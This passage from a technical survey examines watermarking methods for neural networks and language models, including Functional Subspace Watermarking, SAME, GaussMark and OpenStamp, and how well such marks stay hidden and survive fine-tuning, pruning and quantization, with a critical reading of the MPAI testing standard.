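Functional Subspace Watermarking, released in March 2026, puts the message in a model's hidden states. A hidden state is the list of numbers that a layer passes on for one token (4,096 of them in Llama-2-7B). Someone who modifies a stolen model can change every weight, but the layers must still compute roughly the same things for the model to keep working. The method therefore looks for directions in the hidden states that matter to the model's predictions and that compression barely changes.

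It uses the last token's hidden state r in a middle layer. On 500 samples of ordinary text, the program calculates the slope g of the prediction loss with respect to r, and averages the products into a matrix:

F = average of g g<sup>T</sup>

For a direction u, the number u<sup>T</sup>Fu says how sensitive the loss is to small movements along u. The program also distorts each hidden state in three ways that imitate compression: squeezing it into fewer dimensions, adding noise, and setting a tenth of its numbers to zero. If a(r) is the distorted state, a second matrix records the damage:

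C = average of (r − a(r))(r − a(r))<sup>T</sup>

The program then solves

F u = λ C u

Each solution u has a value λ, its sensitivity divided by its distortion. A direction with a sensitivity of 8 and a distortion of 4 has λ = 2, while one with a sensitivity of 6 and a distortion of 1 has λ = 6 and is the better carrier.

However, moving the hidden state along the directions with the highest λ harms the model, so the method discards directions whose λ is above 60% of the maximum. It also discards those below a ten-thousandth of the maximum, then forms the subspace from the best k of the rest. Without this filtering, Llama-2-7B's perplexity was 7.16 instead of 5.91, and a later attack left only one bit in eight correct.

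To embed the message, the owner chooses a set of secret prompts and one random key vector b<sub>j</sub> per bit, with the vectors at right angles to one another. Let z(x) be the position of the hidden state for prompt x within the subspace, measured from the unmarked model's average. The keyed sum for a bit is b<sub>j</sub>·z(x)/‖b<sub>j</sub>‖, and with y<sub>j</sub> = 1 for a 1 and −1 for a 0, the watermark term for one prompt is

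Σ<sub>j</sub> max(0, 5 − y<sub>j</sub> b<sub>j</sub>·z(x)/‖b<sub>j</sub>‖)

This penalises any sum that is on the wrong side of zero or less than 5 from it. The owner fine-tunes the model with a LoRA adapter to reduce this term, the ordinary loss and a small penalty for changing the hidden states of ordinary text. This took 31 minutes for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 18 minutes for the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning.

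The extractor runs the secret prompts through the model, averages each keyed sum over those prompts, and reads the sign of each average. This is white-box extraction, so the owner must have the model file.

The researchers compared each marked model with an unmarked one that they had also fine-tuned. The two tests in the table, HellaSwag and ARC-Easy (school science questions), had 500 questions each.

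| Model | Perplexity, unmarked → marked | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.30 → 5.91 | 66.4% → 64.8% | 71.6% → 71.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.83 → 6.20 | 68.6% → 67.8% | 79.6% → 75.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.35 → 7.24 | 67.0% → 66.8% | 75.8% → 73.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 16.68 → 17.25 | 68.6% → 69.0% | 77.0% → 77.0% |
| DeepSeek-7B-Chat | 59.52 → 77.31 | 67.4% → 60.4% | 72.2% → 66.2% |

The loss in performance is small in most of these models, but DeepSeek's scores fell by six or seven percentage points on both tests. Perplexity rose in all five models.

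To detect the watermark, the extractor combines the keyed sums into one score, which is high when the sums agree with the message. The next table gives this score, followed by the number of wrong bits. Every published bit accuracy in these tests is a multiple of one eighth, so the message was probably 8 bits long.

| Model | No change | LoRA fine-tuning | 4-bit quantization | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
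| Llama-2-7B | 6.09; 0 | 6.78; 1 | 6.56; 0 | 5.84; 1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.00; 0 | 4.22; 1 | 4.25; 1 | 3.17; 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.09; 0 | 3.47; 1 | 5.25; 0 | 3.14; 2 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.84; 0 | 3.78; 0 | 3.80; 0 | 3.23; 2 |
| DeepSeek-7B-Chat | 3.75; 0 | 0.66; 0 | 3.72; 0 | 1.66; 0 |

The bits alone are weak evidence. Fair coin flips would match all 8 bits once in 256 tries on average. The distilled Llama-3-8B got three bits wrong, and coin flips would do at least that well 36% of the time. The score is more informative because it also includes how far each sum is from zero.

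To turn the score into a false-positive rate, the researchers assume that scores from unmarked models follow a normal distribution. The rate for a threshold T is then ½ erfc(T / (√2 σ<sub>0</sub>)), where σ<sub>0</sub> is the standard deviation of unmarked scores and erfc gives the tail of the normal curve. For DeepSeek, a threshold of 0.57 gives one false positive in a million, so even its score of 0.66 after fine-tuning would exceed it.

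But these very low rates depend on the assumed distribution of scores. The formula centres it on zero, yet the unmarked Qwen model scored 1.37. The researchers published thresholds only for Mistral and DeepSeek, where marked and unmarked scores were easiest to tell apart. For Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, the probability that a randomly chosen marked score is higher than an unmarked one (the area under the ROC curve) was only about 0.9, which doesn't suggest an error rate of one in a million.

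For each model in the distillation tests, the researchers selected the subspace size k that best preserved the score after the attack. An owner has to choose k before knowing what a thief will do. With k = 64, Mistral's score fell from 3.84 to 3.23, but with k = 16 it fell from 4.03 to −4.34, which would count as no watermark. The tests also require the student model to keep the teacher's internal representations. The researchers make no claim about ordinary distillation, where the student can organise its hidden states differently.

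### Teaching the model a private vocabulary

*SAME* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the model an ability that only the owner can use. A language model first looks up each token in a table of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent tokens. *SAME* adds a second table of the same size, with each number chosen at random from −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The owner keeps this private vocabulary as the key, and it never changes.

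To embed the watermark, the program gives the model every training example twice, once with the ordinary embeddings and once with the private ones. The correct answer is the same both times, and the loss is the sum of the two prediction losses. Song and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way for ten passes through about 51,500 instructions and answers. Afterward, the model could answer new questions with either set of embeddings, although the private embeddings were on average about 19 times as long as the ordinary ones.

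Later fine-tuning uses only the ordinary embeddings, but Song and colleagues argue that the private vocabulary should survive it because both vocabularies feed into the same layers. The hidden states from the two vocabularies grow more alike in the deeper layers, so training that adapts those layers to a new task should adapt both. Their measurements support this. The similarity stayed stable while they fine-tuned the model on film reviews and on general instructions, and the private vocabulary worked much better than random embeddings throughout. It also showed no substantial cumulative decline when they fine-tuned one model on four tasks in a row.

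The owner can verify the model in two ways. The first, fixed verification, uses 20 questions included in the training data, such as "What is this model's watermark?" These questions appear only in the private vocabulary, and their answers contain a secret marker word. The owner later asks the questions and counts how often the marker appears. It appeared every time after fine-tuning on each of nine datasets.

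For semantic verification, the owner writes any new question in the private vocabulary and checks whether the answer makes sense. This doesn't depend on a fixed list of questions that might leak, but the results are much weaker. The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning on each task.

| Task | Ordinary vocabulary | Private vocabulary | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 95.1% | 68.2% | 50% |
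| AG News (which of four topics?) | 95.3% | 62.9% | 25% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 88.9% | 56.2% | 50% |
| MMLU (exam questions with four options) | 72.9% | 28.0% | 25% |

On MMLU, accuracy with the private vocabulary was hardly better than guessing. But even a valid guess may be evidence of a watermark. An unmarked Qwen3-8B scored 0% on SST-2 with the private vocabulary, presumably because it could not produce a usable answer.

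For longer answers, Song and colleagues use BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts. The marked model scored 85.6 on general instructions. When they corrupted 500 of the 4,096 numbers in each private embedding, the answers became repetitive or incoherent but still scored about 76. An owner would want a threshold with a known false-positive rate before accusing anyone, but they don't set one for either form of verification.

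The method worked in models with about 1 billion to 20 billion weights, including Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GPT-OSS. Larger models generally learned the private vocabulary better. Results varied more for small models and for GPT-OSS-20B, a mixture-of-experts model. Different model families also needed different settings. For example, the Llama models used private numbers of 0.1 instead of 0.5. Song and colleagues have no rule for choosing this size in advance.

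To check for the watermark, the owner has to insert the private embeddings directly into the model's input layer. A service that accepts only text doesn't allow this, so the owner will usually need the model file, even though the check looks only at the model's answers.

### Reading a mark in the weights from generated text

*GaussMark* (Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, 2025) puts a text watermark into the weights. Such a mark can trace text and help identify a stolen model offered as a service, since the owner can prompt the model and test the text it returns. *Echoes within the Reasoning* describes a mark for the same situation, but the owner reads it from token probabilities, so it fails if the service returns only text.

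To embed the GaussMark watermark, the owner adds a small random number to each weight in one matrix of the model. The numbers come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and the full list of them, ξ, is the key. Given a text y and the prompt x, the detector uses the original model p<sub>θ</sub> to calculate

ψ = ξ · ∇<sub>θ</sub> log p<sub>θ</sub>(y | x) / (σ ‖∇<sub>θ</sub> log p<sub>θ</sub>(y | x)‖)

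The gradient ∇<sub>θ</sub> log p<sub>θ</sub>(y | x) is the direction to move the weights to make this text more likely. If the marked model wrote the text, the gradient tends to align with ξ, which makes ψ large. For example, suppose a model has only two weights, ξ is (0.02, −0.01), σ is 0.01 and the gradient is (3, −4). Then ψ = 0.10 / (0.01 × 5) = 2.

If a text is independent of the key, ψ follows a standard normal distribution exactly, regardless of the text's content or author. The probability that ψ is 2 or more is therefore 2.3%. This gives the false-positive rate a much firmer basis than the assumed curve in Functional Subspace Watermarking, because the owner generated the randomness in ξ.

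Block and colleagues found that GaussMark had little effect on the quality of the model's output. On school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored 61.1% with the mark and 63.0% without it, while two other models scored slightly higher with the mark. All three differences are small enough to be chance. Detection is less reliable. In *OpenStamp*, Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) tested GaussMark on 200-token texts at a false-positive rate of 1%. It detected 84.6% of the texts from Llama-2-7B and 74.6% of the texts from Mistral-7B. *MarkTune* (2025) proposes further training to improve GaussMark's balance between detection and text quality.

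Bakshi and colleagues' method, OpenStamp, adds a matrix ΔW = GSP to the model's last layer, which turns the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. P rearranges the hidden state so that passages with similar meanings lie close together, S uses the result to select among several secret lists of tokens, and G raises the scores of the tokens on the selected lists. A paraphrase will usually select similar lists, which helps the watermark survive rewording.

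The detector adds up the logarithm of a ratio for each token:

Λ = Σ<sub>t</sub> log [p<sub>marked</sub>(token t) / p<sub>original</sub>(token t)]

A token adds 0.41 to the total if its probability is 30% in the marked model and 20% in the original, and subtracts 0.22 if those probabilities are 8% and 10%. Bakshi and colleagues divide the total by the number of tokens. They detected over 99% of marked 200-token texts at a false-positive rate of 1%, with little loss of quality.

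Unlike ψ, this score has no single known distribution for all unmarked text. Its typical value depends on who or what wrote the text, so the owner has to set the threshold using examples. The owner also has to keep the original last layer private, since anyone who had it could subtract it from the marked layer and recover ΔW.

Both methods test whether a particular model wrote a text, whereas an extractor that reads the weights tests whether a file contains the mark. With the file, the owner of a GaussMark model could subtract the original weights and compare the difference with ξ across the whole matrix. With only text, the owner needs enough of it, because each token carries very little of this information. Anything that changes the model's writing can also weaken the evidence, even if the marked weights stay the same.

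In *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, released in November 2026, Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2027) marked two models with OpenStamp, modified them and tested texts of 64 tokens. They set the threshold for Λ at log 100, or about 4.6, which guarantees a false-positive rate of at most 1% on text from the original model. They found no false positives in 500 such texts per model.

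| Modification | Detected, Llama-2-7B | Detected, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 85.4% |
| 8-bit quantization | 94.8% | 86.0% |
| Pruning 30% of the weights | 90.8% | 85.6% |
| 500 steps of LoRA fine-tuning on web text | 28.8% | 11.6% |

Fine-tuning ruined detection even though Shekhar and colleagues had kept the marked layer fixed, so someone with the file would still have found ΔW intact. The attack did not reduce fluency either, since the fine-tuned models predicted the reference text slightly better than before.

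The area under the curve was still 0.975 for Llama and 0.930 for Mistral, so most texts from the fine-tuned models scored higher than unmarked ones, even though they didn't reach the threshold. An owner should be able to detect more of them by collecting longer texts or setting the threshold from unmarked examples.

Shekhar and colleagues also worked out why some modifications do more harm than others. At each token, let d be the list of changes that the watermark makes to the token scores and r the list of changes that the later modification makes. If q is the marked model's probability distribution over tokens, the average evidence per token changes by

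Cov<sub>q</sub>(d, r) + ε, where |ε| ≤ ⅛ osc(d) osc(r)<sup>2</sup>

The covariance is negative when the modification tends to lower the scores that the watermark raised. The term osc is the gap between the largest and smallest number in a list. For fine-tuned Llama, the loss predicted from the covariance was 0.216 per token, and the measured loss was 0.211. Quantization and pruning also changed the scores, but in directions mostly unrelated to the watermark, so the loss was at most about 0.01 per token.

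In the worst case, where an attacker aims the modification perfectly, a change in Llama's token scores with a gap of only 0.44 could halve the evidence. Pruning produced an average gap of 7.91 but did little damage. Because the researchers' guarantee has to cover the worst case, its upper limit on the share of missed texts came out at 100% for every model and modification, including the unmodified models. The covariance therefore helps explain what happened, but an owner can't yet use the guarantee to predict how reliable detection will be.

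### How much these marks can carry

Methods that write a watermark directly into the weights carry far more bits than methods that use hidden states, and the watermarks in generated text carry no bits.

| Method | The owner reads | Payload |
|---|---|---|
| EmMark | Quantized weights, minus the originals | 40 bits per 4-bit layer in the main tests, up to 100 |
| Rearranged weights | Order and scale of the weights | 512 bits in a 7-billion-weight Llama |
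| *SEAL* | Hidden states for chosen facts | For example, 64 or 256 bits |
| Functional Subspace Watermarking | Hidden states for secret prompts | Up to 16 bits |
| SAME | Answers to privately encoded questions | Detection only |
| GaussMark and OpenStamp | Generated text | Detection only |

EmMark could insert up to 100 bits per layer without reducing the model's quality, or 19,200 bits across the 192 quantized layers of OPT-2.7B. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes the 512-bit scheme, which stores its message by rewriting the weights without changing the function they compute. *SEAL*, a different method from the adapter scheme of the same name described earlier, edits the model to tie its hidden states to secret bits. The edit changes the internal representation of a subject such as Paris but preserves the facts the model gives about it.

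In Functional Subspace Watermarking, the key vectors must be at right angles to each other, so the watermark can't have more bits than the subspace has dimensions. The practical limit is lower, because perplexity barely changed up to 16 bits but rose above 150 at 32 and 64. Sixteen bits can number 65,536 customers, but they leave no room to correct errors if every number is in use.

A detection-only mark can still identify a customer if the owner marks each customer's model with a different key and tests the suspect model with every key. With GaussMark and 10,000 customers, keeping the overall chance of a false accusation below one in a million would require a false-positive probability of one in ten billion for each test, or a ψ of about 6.4. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* gives each licensee a separate mark more directly, but only in mixture-of-experts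 models.

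## Measuring imperceptibility

Imperceptibility and secrecy need separate tests. The owner measures imperceptibility by comparing how marked and unmarked networks perform on the same test data. For secrecy, someone without the key tries to tell marked weights from unmarked ones. Papers often treat good results on the network's task, or weights that look like unmarked ones, as evidence that nobody could find the watermark, but neither replaces the secrecy test.

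### How many training runs a fair test needs

Two training runs of the same network rarely reach the same accuracy, because each starts from different random weights and usually processes the examples in a different order. Comparing one marked network with one unmarked network therefore shows little about the watermark's effect unless the difference in accuracy is large.

Wang and Kerschbaum (2019) embed the RIGA watermark through the training loss and read it with a small neural network. They trained over 1,000 networks with different random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random choices). The table gives the average accuracy, followed by the range that appears to cover 95% of the runs.

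| Task | No watermark | 256-bit watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 97.92% (97.21–98.32%) | 97.80% (96.97–98.57%) |
| Classifying faces as male or female | 95.05% (94.74–95.96%) | 96.15% (95.02–96.72%) |
| Judging the sentiment of food reviews | 83.89% (82.72–84.55%) | 83.33% (82.40–84.32%) |

The ranges for unmarked networks are 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points wide, so two unmarked networks could easily differ by half a point.

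Wang and Kerschbaum conclude that RIGA does not affect accuracy, but more precisely, the effect is small compared with the variation between runs. With hundreds of networks in each group, the averages would be precise enough to show that the 0.56-point loss on food reviews is real. The 1.1-point gain on faces may also be real. Wang and Kerschbaum suggest that the extra loss terms reduced overfitting, but they trained the unmarked networks without any regularizer, so a developer might get the same gain from ordinary weight decay.

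Most testers need far fewer runs. If accuracy has a standard deviation of s between runs, and the tester trains n networks of each kind, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of s√(2/n). For the digit networks, s is about 0.28 points. One network of each kind gives a standard error of 0.40 points, and 16 of each give 0.10, enough to detect a real loss of about 0.2 points. Differences of this size matter when people rank methods. For example, Li and Liu report an average accuracy loss of 0.85% for their own watermark and 0.57% for a competing one.

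An owner who marks networks after training can compare each marked copy with its own original. This removes the variation between the originals from the comparison, so the owner needs fewer networks to measure the watermark's effect.

### What accuracy hides

A classifier's accuracy depends only on whether its top answer is right. Suppose that watermarking lowers the probability a network gives to the correct class of a picture from 0.9 to 0.55. The top answer is still correct, but the cross-entropy, −log p, rises from 0.105 to 0.598. A watermark can therefore make a network much less confident without changing any of its answers, which matters to anyone who uses the probabilities to decide when to ask a human.

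Perplexity plays the same role for language models, since it is the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token. Functional Subspace Watermarking lowered Llama-2-7B's HellaSwag score by eight questions out of 500, which could easily be chance. It also raised the model's perplexity by the equivalent of 0.11 more cross-entropy per token, which is better evidence of a small decline in performance because it is averaged over far more predictions.

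Average accuracy can also hide damage to one part of the task. If a test has ten equally common classes, a five-point fall in accuracy on one of them lowers the average by only half a point. In medical diagnosis, that class might be the most important.

Networks that produce images need other measures. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares an output with the correct image pixel by pixel:

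PSNR = 10 log<sub>10</sub>(max<sup>2</sup> / MSE)

Here max is the largest pixel value and MSE is the average squared difference between pixels. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of the two images. For networks that divide a scene into regions, the usual measure is the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over the classes.

### The MPAI standard

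MPAI's *Neural Network Traceability* (2025) sets out a common procedure for such tests. IEEE (2024) had already published the first version as one of its own standards. Testers score a watermarking method on imperceptibility, robustness and the computation it requires. They keep the payload fixed, because a method could otherwise look better simply by carrying fewer bits.

The tester takes M unmarked networks and D messages of equal length, and embeds each message in each network. Five networks and ten messages would give 50 marked networks. The tester then runs all the networks on the same test data and reports their performance. If a network's output means nothing on its own, such as a list of numbers for another network to process, the tester first connects the network to others until the combined output can be judged.

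The procedure has several gaps. For a watermark embedded during training, the standard only requires the tester to evaluate the marked network on its task, not to compare it with an unmarked one. It requires 95% confidence limits for measurements of computational resources but not of task performance, which needs them just as much because results vary with the random seed. It also calls for datasets with at least ten times as many entries as the network has trainable weights. A network with ten million weights would need 100 million examples, but MPAI's own tests use CIFAR-10, which has 60,000.

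The standard also has no score for secrecy, so even a conspicuous watermark could get full marks for imperceptibility.

In 2026, MPAI published a companion specification that applies the procedure to three methods. In its terms, an architect designs the network, a trainer trains it, a tracker supplies the watermark, and a distributor passes the marked model on to users. Anyone who modifies the model counts as an attacker, including a paying customer who prunes it to run on a phone.

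### MPAI's results for three methods

No-Constraint Traceability replaces the values of N randomly chosen weights at a chosen point in training, then lets training continue normally, without freezing those weights as Tondi and colleagues' method does. The mark is zero-bit, and the owner detects it by checking whether the weights at those positions still correlate with the inserted values. MPAI counts the mark as detected at a 5% significance level, which would also accept about one unrelated model in 20. The correlations in its tests, however, were far above the detection threshold.

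Regularization Term Watermarking is the 2017 method of Uchida and colleagues. Trigger-Based Watermarking is a black-box method that trains the network to give agreed labels to pictures unrelated to its task. MPAI counts this watermark as present if the network returns the agreed label for more than 40% of those pictures.

MPAI reports the harm to each network as its "impact":

impact = |P<sub>unmarked</sub> − P<sub>marked</sub>| / P<sub>unmarked</sub> × 100%

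For classifiers, the performance P is given as top-1 accuracy in the text beside the formula, but as classification error in the general settings and the summary of results. The figures only make sense for error, because one impact is 175% and accuracy cannot fall by more than 100%. If marking raises a network's error from 10% to 10.5%, the impact is 5% when calculated from error but only 0.6% from accuracy.

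MPAI does not list the original errors of the two classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet8, but its robustness results allow a rough estimate. Random guessing among ten classes is wrong 90% of the time. The most damaging modifications raised VGG16's error by up to 841%, which suggests that its original error was about 10%. The same calculation gives roughly 18% to 20% for ResNet8.

MPAI tested the 2017 method with four values of λ, the weight of the watermark term. Each cell gives the impact, then the share of wrong bits.

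| λ | VGG16 | ResNet8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5%; 14% | 7%; 25% |
| 0.01 | 2%; 0% | 5%; 0% |
| 0.1 | 5%; 0% | 6%; 0% |
| 1 | 11%; 0% | 7%; 0% |

At λ = 0.001, the watermark term was too weak to embed the whole message, although the accompanying text describes every mark as successfully retrieved. At 0.01, the value Uchida and colleagues used, the extractor made no errors. The 2% impact on VGG16 is about 0.2 percentage points of error, and the 5% impact on ResNet8 is about one point.

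Much of the variation in this table is probably chance. The impact was larger at λ = 0.001 than at 0.01 for both networks, even though a weaker watermark term should interfere less with the task. The formula makes this noise harder to recognise because it ignores the direction of change, so a 5% improvement looks the same as a 5% decline. Averaging more runs wouldn't help, because chance differences can't cancel out when they are all positive, so a tester should average the signed differences instead.

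The direct-substitution method, No-Constraint Traceability, did much more damage in some cases. The next table gives its impact on ResNet8.

| Inserted at epoch | 64 weights | 512 weights | 4,096 weights | 16,144 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| 5 | 11% | 6% | 8% | 3% |
| 50 | 11% | 8% | 5% | 26% |
| 90 | 13% | 2% | 30% | 175% |

Replacing 16,144 weights of ResNet8 at the start of training did almost no harm, because the other weights had time to adapt. Replacing the same number at epoch 90 increased the error by 175%, which would leave the network wrong on about half the pictures. (MPAI's summary gives 192%, but the conclusion is the same.) The harm also depends on the size of the network. The usual ResNet8 has about 78,000 weights, so this mark would replace about a fifth of them. VGG16 has well over ten million, and the same late mark increased its error by only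 1%.

The following table compares all three methods, with the range of impacts across the settings tested.

| Method | Impact, VGG16 | Impact, ResNet8 | Batches needed to embed | Extra time per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-Constraint Traceability | 0–14% | 0–175% | 0 | 0% |
| Regularization Term Watermarking | 2–11% | 5–7% | 500 | 17% |
| Trigger-Based Watermarking | 7–28% | 7–16% | 504 | 63% |

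Substituting weights takes almost no time because the program only copies numbers into place. Methods like the 2017 one don't always add as much as 17%, since the similar NeuralMark added only about 7% in its developers' tests. The trigger-based method was the slowest, adding at least 7%, perhaps because the network has to learn an additional task.

MPAI also tested direct substitution on other kinds of networks, replacing 512 weights before training. The impact was 8.7% on the region overlap of DeepLabV3, 3.2% on the PSNR of the image generator pix2pix, and zero on RDN, a network that enlarges images. These percentages are not comparable. PSNR is logarithmic, so a 3.2% fall from 20 decibels would mean the squared pixel error had grown by about 16%.

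### How an outsider looks for a mark

Wang and Kerschbaum define covertness, their term for secrecy, with a guessing game. A coin flip decides whether the attacker receives a marked or an unmarked network. The mark is covert if no practical algorithm can guess which one it is correctly much more than half the time. The attacker can win without reading the message or knowing which weights carry it.

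The simplest check is to plot a histogram of each layer's weights and look for outliers or extra peaks. That would expose the 2017 key that used single weights, the enlarged weights of Liu and colleagues, and the two spikes that Adam can create.

An attacker can also measure the variance of the weights, which the watermark term increases. *Attacks on Digital Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (Wang and Kerschbaum, 2019) used such changes in the weight distribution to detect the 2017 method. An increase too small to see in a histogram can still be measurable, because sampling error in the standard deviation is only about half a percent in a layer of 36,864 weights. It is harder for the attacker to know what the variance would have been without a watermark, since training settings also change it, but similar unmarked models can provide a baseline.

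A more powerful approach is to train a detector. Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed this test, known as a property inference attack. It has four steps:

1. Train many networks with the same architecture as the suspect model, on similar data.
2. Embed watermarks in some of them, using the method that the owner probably used.
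3. Train a classifier to tell the marked weights from the unmarked ones.
4. Run the classifier on the suspect model.

In *RIGA*, Wang and Kerschbaum tested whether a detector could tell marked networks from unmarked ones, using 1,024 of each for each of three watermarking methods. They assumed the attacker knew the training data, the architecture and the marked layer. On 200 new networks, the detector's accuracy was above 90% for every method not designed to hide the mark, and mostly above 95%.

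One of the three methods, DeepSigns, writes its message into the activations that certain secret inputs produce. It changed the weight distribution least, yet the detector still found it more than 90% of the time. Similar histograms are therefore weak evidence that a watermark is hidden. Yao and colleagues argue that an attacker would struggle to detect NeuralMark because the weight distributions of ResNet-18 and ViT-B/16, another image classifier, look nearly identical with and without the mark. That similarity would defeat the simplest checks, but a trained detector might still find the mark. The same is true of Tondi and colleagues' fixed weights, whose spread in the forgery detector was within 0.4% of that of the ordinary weights.

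Training thousands of networks is practical only when they are small. *StegaINR4MIH* (2024), which hides pictures inside small networks that each represent an image, describes a test that needs less computation, with 100 marked and 100 clean networks. It reduces each network's weights to a histogram with 100 bars and trains a support vector machine, a simple classifier, on those 100 numbers. However, a histogram discards the order of the weights and any relationships between them.

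Even 200 training runs of a large language model would be far too expensive. An attacker could instead mark many copies of public models, if the embedding method takes as little compute as EmMark. It is unclear whether a detector trained on some models would work on another with a different training history.

### Training the mark to evade detection

RIGA hides its mark by including a detector in the training process. The detector receives the marked layer's weights, sorted by size so that the arbitrary order of the neurons makes no difference. Its output F<sub>det</sub>(w) is close to 1 when the weights w look unmarked and close to 0 when they look marked. The program alternates between improving the detector and adjusting the network to minimise

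E<sub>0</sub> + λ<sub>1</sub>E<sub>wm</sub> − λ<sub>2</sub> log F<sub>det</sub>(w)

Here E<sub>0</sub> is the task loss and E<sub>wm</sub> is the watermark term. Wang and Kerschbaum set λ<sub>1</sub> to 0.01 and λ<sub>2</sub> to 0.1. The term −log F<sub>det</sub> is 0.105 when the detector's output is 0.9 and 2.303 when it is 0.1, so training moves the weights towards values that the detector classifies as normal.

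This term reduced the accuracy of the property inference attack from above 90% to rarely more than 60%, and it also worked for the other two methods. On 200 test networks, guessing has a standard error of 3.5 points, so a steady 60% would mean that some trace of the mark remained. A detector with that accuracy would still be of little use to a thief with one suspect file. If one model in ten on a download site is marked, a positive result from a detector that is right 95% of the time on both marked and unmarked models raises the probability of a mark from 10% to 68%. A detector that is right 60% of the time raises it only to 14%.

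This protection takes a lot of computation to set up, because Wang and Kerschbaum trained 500 unmarked networks for each task to supply examples of normal weights. It also hides the mark only from detectors similar to the one used in training. An attacker who examined other features, such as relationships between layers, might still detect it.

*DICTION* (2022) avoids the extra detector by putting the message in a layer's activations for images of random noise. A second neural network learns to map the marked network's activations to the owner's message and the original network's activations to a random message. Because the mark doesn't use ordinary images, the marked network can keep its usual activations for them.

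The mark had little effect on task performance. Embedding 256 bits changed the accuracy of four classifiers by between −0.19 and +0.30 percentage points. To test secrecy, the researchers trained a detector on 700 marked and 700 unmarked versions of LeNet, a small digit classifier. The detector was right about 50% of the time on 200 new networks, no better than guessing.

However, the detector never exceeded 60% even on the networks used to train it. The mark may have left almost no trace, or the detector may have been too weak to learn. Running the same detector on a mark known to be visible would settle the question. Wang and Kerschbaum made this comparison by testing each method with and without hiding. Both groups used 256-bit messages in their detection tests. In the 2017 method, the variance of the weights grows with the number of bits, so a mark that evades detection at 256 bits may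 be detected at 2,048.

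## Testing robustness to fine-tuning, pruning and quantization

A robustness test modifies a marked network, reads the watermark again and measures how well the network still does its task. The last measurement matters because removing the watermark doesn't help a thief if the network no longer works.

### How ordinary modifications change a keyed sum

Pruning deletes the smallest weights, which contribute least to a keyed sum. The effect is easiest to calculate for the fixed weights of Tondi and colleagues, where each sum starts as the total of the squared marked weights for that bit. If the weights follow a Laplace distribution, the smallest half of them make up 3% of this total, the smallest 80% make up 22%, and the smallest 90% make up 40%. Deleting the same fractions of weights at random would remove 50%, 80% and 90% of the total on average.

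Pruning cannot reverse the sign of such a sum either, because every remaining term has the right sign. A bit is at risk only if all of its weights are pruned, and even then the extractor outputs 1 for a sum of zero, which is right about half the time. For a 256-bit message with 18 weights per bit, the expected number of wrong bits is about 0.01 after 60% pruning, 2 after 80% and 19 after 90%. This fits the results of Tondi and colleagues, who found no errors up to 60% pruning in three networks. Errors appeared only when the networks misclassified more than half of their test pictures. In the 2017 method, a keyed sum mixes positive and negative terms, so pruning can more easily flip a bit.

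Quantization rounds each weight up or down by at most half the spacing between permitted values. If a layer's weights run from −0.5 to 0.5, the largest rounding error is about 0.002 with 8 bits and 0.033 with 4 bits. These errors largely cancel in a sum over many weights. Tondi and colleagues add that quantization preserves the signs of the weights, and their extractor made no extra errors even at 4 bits. However, their conversion to 8 bits had already raised the network's test error to around 50% or more. Quantizing to 8 bits normally does little harm, so their conversion was probably unusually crude. The 4-bit result is therefore weak evidence about whether the watermark survives in a quantized network that still works.

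Each step of fine-tuning moves a weight by the learning rate times the slope of the loss, and these small moves add up over thousands of steps. The slopes are small when a network already does the task well. If a classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, the slope with respect to that class's score is 0.01 in size. On a new ten-class task, a fresh output layer gives each class a probability of about 0.1, so the slope for the correct class is about 0.9, or 90 times as large. Retraining on a new task therefore tends to move the weights further than more training on the original task, at least at first.

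Fine-tuning on the original task sometimes damages a watermark more than retraining on a new one, so a tester should try both. Tondi and colleagues embedded 1,024 bits in a traffic-sign classifier, with six weights per bit. Fine-tuning on traffic signs corrupted 9.7% of the bits, while retraining on CIFAR-10 corrupted only 0.1%.

### A test protocol

In MPAI's protocol, the tester watermarks several networks as in the imperceptibility tests, then applies the same modification to them and to the unmarked originals. The tester counts missed marks, false alarms and wrong message symbols, and repeats the procedure for each kind and strength of modification. The ranges for ordinary modifications are as follows.

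| Modification | Range |
|---|---|
| Adding random noise | Standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.3 times that of the layer's weights |
| Pruning the smallest weights | 1% to 90% of each layer, or up to 99.99% of a single layer |
| Pruning at random | 1% to 10% of all weights |
| Quantization | 32 bits down to 2 |
| Fine-tuning or retraining on a new task | Up to half as many epochs as the original training |

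An epoch is one pass through the training data. The protocol also covers distillation and overwriting.

Including unmarked networks is a good idea, but it would be better to report their results separately from those of the marked networks. The protocol divides the number of false alarms by the total number of networks, marked and unmarked. Five networks and ten messages give 50 marked networks and 5 unmarked ones, so a detector that found a mark in every network would have a false-alarm rate of 9% instead of 100%. The average symbol error rate also includes the unmarked networks, where the decoder can only guess. If the symbols are bits, even a perfect decoder would have an average error rate of about 4.5%.

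The protocol sets no learning rate and no limit on how much damage a copy may suffer. In *SoK*, Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) used stricter rules to compare eleven watermarks for image classifiers. They limited attackers who modify the network to a third of the training data, reasoning that someone with plenty of labelled data could train a model instead of stealing one. They counted a copy as usable only if its accuracy was no more than five percentage points below the marked network's.

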